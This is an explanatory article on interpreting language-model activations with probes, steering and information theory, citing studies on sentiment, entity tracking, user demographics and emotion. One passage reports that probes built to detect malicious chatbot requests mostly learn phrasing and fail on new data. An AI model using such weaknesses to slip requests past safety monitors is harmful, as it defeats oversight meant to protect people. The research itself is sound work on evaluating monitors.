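| Countdown puzzles solved | 33.1% | 58.7% |
| Language model: average accuracy on standard tests | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model: next-token loss (nats) | 2.35 | 2.39 |

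All the taxi models chose a legal next turn every time in ordinary tests, so their scores were identical. The vectors became much more compact, but the models were still far from treating all routes to the same junction alike, as a true belief state would require. The guarantee applies only when both predictions are perfect.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from belief states. Models trained to predict several tokens ahead, which have no such guarantee, did equally well on detours, needed 58 effective dimensions and solved 57.3% of the Countdown puzzles. On ordinary language, the gain in accuracy was small and the next-token loss was slightly worse.

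Other measurements show more directly that the vectors contain information about later text. On short children's stories, linear probes on these vectors predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead better than probes on a standard model did, with no loss of accuracy on the next token. In the large language model, the extra network could draft upcoming text from a single vector. On Wikipedia articles, the main model accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens at a time, although the network was trained to look only two steps ahead. Teoh and colleagues did not examine which features of the text the vectors represent, so these results don't show whether the extra loss makes a writer's intent easier to find.

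### Why trained networks form belief states anyway

Shai and colleagues make a stronger claim about ordinary training. In the 2024 post that first presented their results, they argue that a network must carry out the full process of updating beliefs about the source to predict the next token optimally, even if its final layer then drops some of the distinctions between those beliefs.

This is right if "represent" only means having access to a distinction, because an ideal predictor must have access to every distinction that affects its later predictions. But a stored copy of the text provides that access, and the hand-built transformer has nothing more in its residual stream. A low loss does not imply the stronger claim that the beliefs appear as a linear pattern.

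However, the linear pattern keeps appearing in trained networks, so something about training must make it likely. One likely reason is that the same belief helps with many predictions, so computing it once takes fewer resources than learning a separate rule for each text. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn found that training also reinforces features that become useful only at later tokens.

The transformer's design also affects the encoding. Exact belief updating processes tokens one after another, while an attention layer processes them all at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski and colleagues) shows how a transformer trained on Mess3 handles this difference. Its first attention layer adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. This gives an approximate belief,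 which later layers turn into the exact one.

The same account fails for random-random-XOR. The LessWrong post *Constrained Belief Updates and Geometric Structures in...*, which grew out of a 2025 hackathon, applied the equations to that process and found that earlier tokens should contribute nothing, because they reveal information about the machine's current state only in combination. Yet the post's four-layer transformer still learned the process fairly well; the minimum possible loss was 89% of its actual loss. The belief states were linearly decodable from all its layers together, so training had found a linear encoding that the task doesn't require, and the theory doesn't yet explain how.

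Training can also leave a network representing information it doesn't need for prediction. In another forum post, *Toy transformers may represent belief-state geometry optimally but not minimally*, the source included a coin flip that affected later tokens only for a while. The transformer's activations still contained the result long after that. Removing the result from the activations sharply increased the loss while the flip still affected upcoming tokens, but had no effect on the predictions afterwards.

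Narrowing the residual stream did not remove the useless information, probably because attention could recover the result from the text. The narrower networks dropped results only when the source had many such coins, and they dropped the oldest first.

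## What a successful probe shows

A network can reach a low loss without storing information about a writer as a linear pattern, so researchers have to check each trained model for such patterns, usually with probes. A probe can succeed for several reasons, only some of which involve what the model learned from predicting text.

### How a probing study works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents whether the writer of a product review was paid.

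1. The researcher collects 4,000 reviews, half of them by paid writers, and sets aside another 1,000 for testing.
2. They run each review through the model, without changing its parameters, and record the activations at one layer and one token. The last token is a common choice because by then the model has read the whole review.
3. They fit a classifier to the 4,000 recorded vectors. A linear probe computes $\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant it learns, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.
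4. They apply the probe to the 1,000 reserved reviews and count how many it gets right.

The probe must be tested on the reserved reviews. If the vector has 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels on 4,000 texts, even random labels, so its accuracy on the texts it learned from is not evidence that the model represents the property. Researchers also tend to try every layer, and if there are forty layers, the best test score is partly luck. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, recommends reporting the trend across layers as well as the best score, and repeating the study with different random seeds and data splits.

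### The text already contains the information

A model computes its activations from the text. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, therefore limits what they can reveal:

$$I(Y; H) \le I(Y; X)$$

Here $Y$ is the property, $X$ is the text, $H$ is the activations and $I$ is the mutual information. A perfect reader could work out from the review anything about payment that can be learned from the activations.

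A model's activations usually contain as much information about a property as the text itself does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two amounts are equal if no two texts produce the same activations, because the text can then in principle be recovered from them. An untrained network with random weights would normally meet this condition too, so the mere presence of information about a property is weak evidence that training put it there. It matters more how easily a simple probe can extract the information and whether the model uses it.

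The theorem is about ideal readers, who already know everything about how texts relate to the property, whereas a probe is fitted only to labelled examples. If a linear probe is trained on statements about European capitals and then correctly classifies one about Australia's capital, the letters alone can't have provided the answer. The model's parameters must have supplied some knowledge, though perhaps only of which words tend to occur together.

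### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the idea of a limited reader precise. They choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor $f$ in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

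The usable information is how much the loss falls when the reader sees $X$, compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the decrypted one but is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

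Computation inside a network can make information in a text usable by a linear probe. Suppose a text contains two random bits and the property is whether they differ. The text determines the property, so the mutual information between them is one bit. No weighted sum of the two bits predicts the property better than guessing, so a linear probe on the text gets zero usable bits. If a layer of the network computes whether the bits differ and stores the answer in one entry of its activations, a linear probe on that layer gets the full bit.

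For linear regression with errors of a fixed size, usable information is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the property, so the $R^2$ scores in the belief-state experiments measured the information usable by a linear probe. A linear probe is a sensible choice because transformer layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream.

Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that probing should estimate ordinary mutual information. Any probe's loss gives a lower bound on this information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode a property or the probe has merely learned the task.

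They also conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model, because the activations contain as much information as the sentence. They recommend that future work measure how easily information can be extracted, a quantity close to the one Xu and colleagues define.

Pimentel and colleagues trained powerful probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and from fixed vectors, one for each word, that ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits without either input, 0.39 bits given the fixed vector, and 0.23 bits given BERT's activations. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT scored slightly worse than the fixed vectors. If the scores were true mutual information, BERT could not score worse, because its activations also identify the word. Pimentel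 and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data, so even their probes measured what a probe could learn from a limited number of examples.

### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe itself learns. They studied ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. For the real task, a probe predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

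| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The more complex probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the task with random labels, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. The linear probe also memorised many of the random labels.

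Control tasks also have weaknesses. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language, so a good probe should not be penalised for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting the model scored 74.48% on random labels. This would have made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, though other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. The table supports this doubt, since the same linear probe memorised better from some activations than from others.

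For properties of whole texts, researchers need controls that match what the probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would help it recover a correct answer when copied across. Early positions help more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. To test for this, one of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

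*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures effort directly, by counting the bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the activations. The sender first transmits a small block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this with larger and larger blocks. If the labels follow a simple rule in the activations, the probe learns it early and the total number of bits is small.

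On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on random ones. The description length, which is the amount of data needed to send the labels using the probe, was 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. Without a probe, either set would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the layer below, which does not use context, accuracy was misleading because it was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The real labels still had a shorter description length (173 kilobits) than the random ones (302).

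### Did training the model make the difference?

The last row of the table comes from an untrained, random network that Hewitt and Liang put on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on its activations still predicted part of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on the trained layers. The probe can do this because a random network mixes the words of a sentence together without destroying the information about each word, and most words have the same part of speech wherever they appear.

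Trained and untrained networks differ more clearly on harder properties. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. Training raised the probe's accuracy on parts of speech from 95.7% to 97.8%, and on the relation between two phrases, such as a tool and its user, from 69.1% to 75.2%. Only the part of a probe's score that exceeds the untrained network's can support the claim that training on prediction makes models represent hidden properties. Jerpelea's test of his planted variable was stricter, because his control models had learned English but never the order of the hidden states.

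### Simple cues and new datasets

A probe may also rely on obvious features of the wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes trained to detect malicious requests to chatbots. The probes were more than 98% accurate on examples held out from their training datasets. But a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, not the model's activations, scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of test, and usually more than 95%.

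The probes then did badly on new datasets. The accuracy of one trained on activations from Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 99.6% to 29.5% on HarmBench, which contains only malicious requests, so it classed about 70% of them as harmless. Larger models did not help, as probes trained with the same data on two models with 70 billion or more parameters scored 13% and 21%.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content but keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on a Llama model got only 20.6% of one such set right, so it classed about four-fifths of the harmless requests as malicious. When the researchers reworded the same requests, accuracy rose to 96%.

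The paper rightly concludes that these probes mainly learn phrasing and trigger words, but this doesn't show that the models fail to represent harmfulness. In the training data, malicious requests differed from ordinary ones in both phrasing and content, and a probe will use whichever separates them more easily. Training probes on harmful and harmless requests with the same phrasing would be a fairer test of whether the models represent harmfulness.

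*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a probe's score back through the network to the features that produced it. For a toxicity probe, two features in the first layer accounted for most of the traced signal. The paper describes one feature that responds to insults about people's mental capacity. So a probe on a late layer may be detecting little more than the presence of certain words.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a measure of the information about a property that a probe can use beyond what another variable already supplies. Comparing a probe with a word-count classifier is an attempt to estimate this measure, with word counts as the other variable. A high value means the activations add information to the word counts, but that information could be another cue, such as word order, so a test on new data is still necessary.

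### Does the model use the information?

A probe's score can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. After post-training, the small transformers of Li and colleagues still encoded information that they had largely stopped using in their answers. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a study of probes for truth, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) add that an unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the model ignores a property either. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's activations and see how its output changes.

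One method is to remove what the probe found. If the probe's weights are $w$, the researcher replaces the activations $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$ give $(1, -1)$. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every text. If the model then predicts worse, something along that direction affected its predictions. But if paid reviews are also more enthusiastic, the direction probably encodes enthusiasm too, and removing it could harm predictions even if the model never tracks payment. Barez and colleagues also warn that unchanged predictions don't prove the model ignores the information, because it may have a second copy elsewhere.

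Researchers can also swap activations between two inputs. For example, they can run the model on an unpaid review but replace the activation's component along the probe's direction with its value from a paid one. This tests whether a particular value changes the output as expected, whereas removal tests whether the output depends on the information at all. Researchers can't calculate how large the effect should be for a real review, as they could for Li and colleagues' small networks.

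*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a swap can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 2 for paid reviews and 0 for unpaid ones, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the output but is 0 for both kinds of review. Payment therefore does not affect the output through this layer. The table shows the effect of replacing different parts of an unpaid review's activations with those from a paid one.

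| Part swapped in | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Everything | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Component along (1, −1) | (1, −1) | −1 |

Swapping along the diagonal (1, 1) changes the output because it transfers the difference in the first number to the second. Neither review produces the activations (1, 1). Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model, in a layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute that interpretation. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, and they consider swaps there less prone to the problem.

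As a general check, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare every partial swap with a swap of the whole vector. They prove that if the vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. The table follows this rule, since 1 and −1 add up to 0. If one part has a larger effect than the whole vector, the rest must have an opposing effect.

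This happens often when researchers train a direction to change the output as much as possible. In one test, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had to complete a film review with "great" or "terrible". Swapping the entire last vector moved the answer exactly as far as changing the review itself, but swapping only its component along a trained direction moved it three times as far. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the full swap instead. A probe is trained to predict labels rather than to change the output, so its training doesn't favor such directions. In the example with two activations, it would find the first one, and swapping that alone would correctly have no effect.

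Steering changes the activations $h$ to $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector can be a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. Steering shows how adding the vector affects whole passages of generated text, and whether increasing $\alpha$ strengthens the effect. But it can produce activations that no real text produces. It can also change the output without using any representation of the property. If the vector for "paid" directly raises the scores of words such as "amazing" at the output layer, the generated reviews will sound paid even if the model never infers payment from what it reads. Barez and colleagues treat steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, not as an explanation of how the model produces that behaviour. A random vector is a useful comparison because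 it sometimes works almost as well, as one of Levinson's random groups of features did.

### Reading the numbers together

Suppose the study of paid reviews gives these results, where guessing would score 50%:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on 1,000 reserved reviews | 92% |
| Word-count classifier on the same reviews | 89% |
| Probe trained on a control task, with one random label for each product | 70% |
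| Original probe on reviews from another website | 61% |

The first number shows that payment is linearly decodable from the activations for reviews on this website. The second shows that counting words works nearly as well. The probe classified 30 more reviews correctly out of 1,000. On a test set of 200, the same lead would be six reviews, which could easily be luck.

The word-count classifier got 110 reviews wrong and the probe got 80 wrong, so the probe was right on between 30 and 110 of the reviews that the word-count classifier got wrong. If the number is close to 30, the two classifiers mostly fail on the same reviews and probably use the same cues. If it is close to 110, the activations provide information that word counts do not. The researcher already has the data to find the exact number.

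The control task shows that the probe can partly recognise products and memorise their labels. Memorisation could have raised the score on the real task if some products attract mostly paid reviews. The 22-point gap makes it unlikely that memorisation explains the whole score, and the researcher could rule out memorisation by testing only on products the probe has never seen. The gap doesn't show whether the probe relies on cues that paid reviews share across products, such as frequent superlatives.

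On the other website, the probe's advantage over guessing falls from 42 points to 11, so most of what it learned was specific to the first site. The model may still represent payment on both sites but along different directions, in which case a new probe trained on the second site would do well. Or the probe's cut-off may be wrong for the new reviews, which can be checked with the AUROC because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. The word-count classifier should also be tested on the second site. If its accuracy drops to 50%, the probe's remaining 11-point advantage is the best evidence in the study that the activations contain something more general than vocabulary.

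These results support only the claim that a linear probe can tell paid from unpaid reviews on one website, mostly using cues that may be as simple as word choice. They don't show that the model has a general representation of payment, or that its predictions depend on one. Without an untrained network for comparison, they also don't show that learning to predict text made payment easier for the probe to detect. Someone who only wants to filter out paid reviews on that website could use the word counts instead.

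## What models encode about a writer's intent, attitude and identity

A paid reviewer and a satisfied customer may write similar sentences for different purposes. Bender objects that models receive only linguistic form, not the purpose behind it. The best-known statement of this objection is *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which she wrote with Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and conclude that a model trained only on the expressions cannot learn that relation.

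Their example is an octopus that taps an undersea cable used by two people stranded on separate islands to send messages. The octopus has never seen either island, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It can make small talk, but when the islander asks how to use some sticks to fend off an attacking bear, it can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what the words refer to. By this standard, a useful reply would be evidence of understanding if the situation were new and required connecting words to things. Current chatbots answer the bear question easily, but their training text includes accounts of bear attacks, so the answer alone doesn't settle the dispute.

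Andreas accepts that training text never shows the writers' internal states, and that the text as a whole is incoherent because its writers contradict each other. But he argues that individual documents are mostly coherent, because one person usually writes each of them for a particular purpose. He looks for activations that reflect the writer's intention, and for output that depends on those activations. A model could pass both tests and still fail Bender and Koller's test. For example, it could encode that a reviewer is complaining about a hammock but not what a hammock is.

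Andreas also gives examples of model output, which are harder to interpret. In one, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first. But the same model contradicted itself in another example, writing that someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and then that she always made it for them in childhood. OpenAI had trained this version to follow instructions, so its successes are not evidence about pre-training alone.

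### The sentiment neuron

Andreas's clearest example from real text comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict each byte from the ones before it. In English, a byte is usually one character. The training data did not include the star ratings.

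After training, the researchers fitted classifiers to the network's state, using a small number of labelled reviews and a penalty that favours relying on few units. They noticed that a single unit corresponded to sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values fell into two clearly separated groups, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones.

| Method | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
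|---|---|
| One unit with a cut-off | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| Classifier using words and phrases of up to three words | 91.87% |
| Best method at the time | 94.09% |

The phrase classifier did almost as well as the unit, so the accuracy doesn't show that the network detected anything beyond vocabulary. Most film reviewers express their attitude openly. Probes can also score well by memorising labels, but a cut-off on one number has almost no capacity to do that, so the network must have computed something very close to sentiment before anyone supplied labels.

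Radford and colleagues then had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or −1. It produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" at 1 and complained about broken products at −1. All the negative samples contained negative sentences, though some also contained positive ones. The researchers suggest the positive sentences may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

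The steering result suggests that the rest of the network normally uses the unit's value. Steering sometimes works only because it directly raises the scores of certain words, but that is less plausible here because the network outputs single bytes and no letter is typical of complaints. To produce a complaint, the unit has to influence how the network builds words and sentences.

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network represents sentiment so neatly, but they suggest that sentiment may be very useful for predicting reviews. This is plausible because nearly every review expresses an attitude, which usually lasts throughout and affects many word choices. Few other properties of a writer are as common, persistent and predictive. The average review in the dataset is about 460 bytes long, so a network that recognises a complaint in the first sentence can use this for hundreds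 of predictions.

The researchers also warn that the result depends on the training data. They consider it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to encode the exact sentiment of a review. Even on Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier using all 4,096 units was 95.22% accurate, slightly less than the 95.64% for one using phrases of up to five words. Hospitality and location matter in those reviews but not in product reviews. The unit tracks the attitude a review expresses, which may not be the writer's own if the reviewer was paid.

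### What a text implies but does not say

Attitude shows clearly in the wording, so a better test of inference is a fact that follows from a text without appearing in it. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, give the example of a chest that contains only a key. After "You pick up the key", the chest is empty. This is not stated in the text, but a later sentence in which someone takes an apple out of the chest would make no sense. The chest's state is a hidden property of the situation rather than of the writer, but a coherent writer keeps track of it.

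They studied BART and T5, two models that had learned from general text by reconstructing damaged passages, a task related to next-token prediction but not the same. They then trained the models further on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and on transcripts of simple text-based games. In both kinds of text, they knew the true state of every object after each step. They used a linear probe to read these states from the models' activations. The table gives the percentage of objects, or pairs of objects in the games, for which the probe got everything right.

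| Source of the prediction | Beakers | Games |
|---|---|---|
| BART with both stages of training | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| T5 with both stages of training | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| T5 without the further training | 74.1% | 94.3% |
| Network without pre-training | 62.8% | 81.2% |
| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

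Most of the improvement over the untrained network comes from general pre-training, which supports the claim that models learn to track situations from ordinary text. But for the beakers, the probe is only about ten points better than guessing that nothing has changed, which is right 62.7% of the time. The probe on T5 recovered the complete state of all the beakers in only 14.3% of cases. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that Kim and Schuster later showed that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

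Li and colleagues' editing test is less open to this criticism because it doesn't use a probe. They wrote two texts that began with the same description of the beakers. In one text the first beaker is then drained, and in the other the second is. In the model's activations for the first text, they replaced the ones for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the other text. No real text produced this combination, but if the activations encode the state of each beaker, they should now represent both as empty.

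A model that uses these states should then avoid instructions that drain or pour from either beaker. After the edit, 57.7% of BART's instructions and 75.4% of T5's made sense with both beakers empty. Without the edit, at most 20.4% of BART's and 37.9% of T5's did. The edit changed the output as predicted, though for this test the researchers had trained both models further on artificially generated instructions of the same kind.

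Tests based only on a model's predictions gave less favourable results. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that its own evaluation conflicted with the probing results, and concludes that the models either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it.

Drożdż and Heilbron tested models on short, readable stories in which characters move objects between places. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a continuation with the right final location than to one with a wrong location. Among the Pythia models, which have had no instruction training, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. People who chose between the same kinds of continuation, with limited time to read, were right 79.3% of the time, about as often as a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The models still performed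 well when the researchers replaced the objects with invented words or very unlikely things, so they weren't just guessing where such objects usually belong.

They also compared models from another family, OLMo 2, before and after instruction training. When the models had to answer a question in words, this training raised accuracy by up to 52.4 points. It did not improve accuracy on the comparison of probabilities, where the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The training seems mainly to have taught the models to answer questions about tracking objects, so testing only the answers would have wrongly suggested that it taught them to track objects.

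These stories describe each move, so a model usually has to find the relevant sentence rather than infer an unstated fact, such as that a chest is empty. The results also concern outputs, and a transformer could produce those by looking up the last move when it needs the location. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models tag objects by their order of mention and use the tags to retrieve them. It notes that this work covered situations where nothing changes, and that researchers had studied the mechanism for changes only in toy models.

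### Who the user is

For a chatbot, the user is the writer whose properties matter most. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a "user model" inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They had this chatbot and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play the users in 13,900 conversations, so that the users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status would be known.

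The researchers trained two sets of linear probes. One set read the activations at the end of the user's last message. For the other, they first added the start of a sentence about the relevant attribute, such as "I think the age of this user is". Adding this text is close to asking the model for the answer, so the probes on the unaltered message are better evidence of what the model computes in an ordinary chat.

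In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) later trained a classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words, two-word phrases and short strings of characters. The table compares its accuracy with that of the two sets of probes.

| Method | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe after the added words | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Probe on the user's last message | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
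| Garg's word counts | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Always guessing the most common group | 25% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

The probes on the user's last message did worse than the word counts on every attribute. Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes were probably not just detecting the raw text, because accuracy rose in deeper layers. Garg's comparison weakens this argument, because deeper layers could make the same wording easier for a linear probe to detect.

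Part of the wording came from the programs that played the users. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy on gender fell to 76% and on age to 88%. As Garg points out, the conversations were meant to reflect each attribute, so high scores on them can't establish that the chatbot has a user model, though they don't rule one out.

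Chen and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the chatbot towards one group and then towards a contrasting one, and asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the groups. GPT-4 was right for between 93% and 100% of the questions, whereas guessing would be right at most half the time. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it stated that there were no direct flights, which is hard to explain as a change of vocabulary.

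The directions therefore affect the chatbot's answers, though this doesn't show that it normally infers the attributes and acts on them. An incident in the user study is slight evidence that it does. The researchers showed 19 people the probes' readings on a dashboard while they chatted. One man had not mentioned his gender, but the dashboard displayed "female" and the chatbot recommended dresses.

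In the same study, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Displaying "adult, college-educated, female" to everyone would have been right between 82% and 86% of the time, because all 19 participants had a university degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 64, and 11 were women.

Conversations with real people seem to reveal much less than role-play does. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese reasoning model, to infer users' demographics from their conversations. It did better than always choosing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. The paper also trained linear probes on a smaller model from Google's Gemma family. Probes on later layers beat simple baselines for most attributes, but their macro F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and weight small and large groups equally, mostly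 stayed below 0.3.

The low scores on real conversations fit the theory, because the topic of a conversation often already provides most of the predictive information that a user's age or education would add. The design of *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) could help separate the user's attributes from the topic. The conversations are built from templates, so the researchers can separately control how users introduce themselves and whether they mention stereotyped preferences, such as a preference for beer.

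### Emotion

In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 arranges emotions internally much as people rate them, from pleasant to unpleasant. This arrangement could have come from Claude's extensive post-training. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) tested this by repeating the measurements on the version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that has had only pre-training.

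Claude wrote 205,200 short stories for the replication, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions, using the same 100 topics for every emotion so that topic could not explain the differences. In a sample of 300 stories, none contained the name of its emotion. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The direction along which the resulting vectors vary most accounts for 26.7% of their variation, almost the same as in Claude. It correlates at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 for Claude. Pre-training alone is therefore enough to produce a similar arrangement of emotion vectors.

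Some of this comes from individual words. Gemma's embedding table, which ignores context, yields a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness. For arousal, which separates excited emotions from calm ones, the correlation is only 0.18 in the embedding table and rises to 0.67 about two-thirds of the way through the network. So the network seems to compute arousal mainly from context. However, the arousal result was less stable, and Hollowell doesn't count it as a successful replication.

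Hollowell did not intervene on the activations, so the study doesn't show whether Gemma uses them to predict text. The emotions also belong to the characters in the stories rather than to the writer, which was a program following a request. Its own state did not vary with the emotion in the story.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-trained model, to rate after each sentence of a story how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole, and the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures there. When he rescued them, happiness rose and sadness fell.

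The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations at the end of each sentence, when the model had read the story but not the question. On 500 new stories, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to judge without knowing how much the ratings vary, because if most are close to the average, always predicting the average would also give a small error. For an unrelated set of concepts that the researchers chose arbitrarily, the error was 0.11.

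Their steering experiments show that the activations affect the ratings. Adding a vector for sadness raised the sadness ratings, but also raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings. Steering with the probes' weights at a single layer had little effect because later layers corrected for it, so the researchers had to steer seven layers at once. Steering with the difference between average activations for contrasting sets of text worked at a single layer.

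The probes in this study predict the model's own opinion of the story as a whole. An accurate probe therefore shows that the model forms something like this opinion before anyone asks for it. This is useful evidence about how the model processes text, but it doesn't show that the opinion is correct or that the model represents what the story's author felt or intended.

### Hints, sarcasm and persuasion

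Intent is harder to test than attitude or emotion because people often mean something different from what they say. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models handle other people's mental states, includes several such cases. In one, Rebecca tells her father shortly before her birthday, "I like animals, especially dogs." The benchmark breaks the story into separate beliefs and labels each one. It labels the belief that Rebecca made the remark as true, public and explicit. It labels her belief that a dog would be a good present as private, and a reader has to infer it.

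In another story, Xiao Hong wants the bigger office that her colleague Xiao Li has. A reader has to interpret what she says to him in light of that wish, while remembering that he may not know about it. As in the example of David's lukewarm reference, the story states the motive outright, so the difficulty is keeping track of who knows what.

The argument about prediction applies to these cases too. Rebecca's father is more likely to talk about puppies or the cost of a vet next if she is hinting than if she is answering a question about her hobbies. But hints are much rarer than the opinions in product reviews, and each may affect only the next sentence or two, so tracking them lowers the average loss less.

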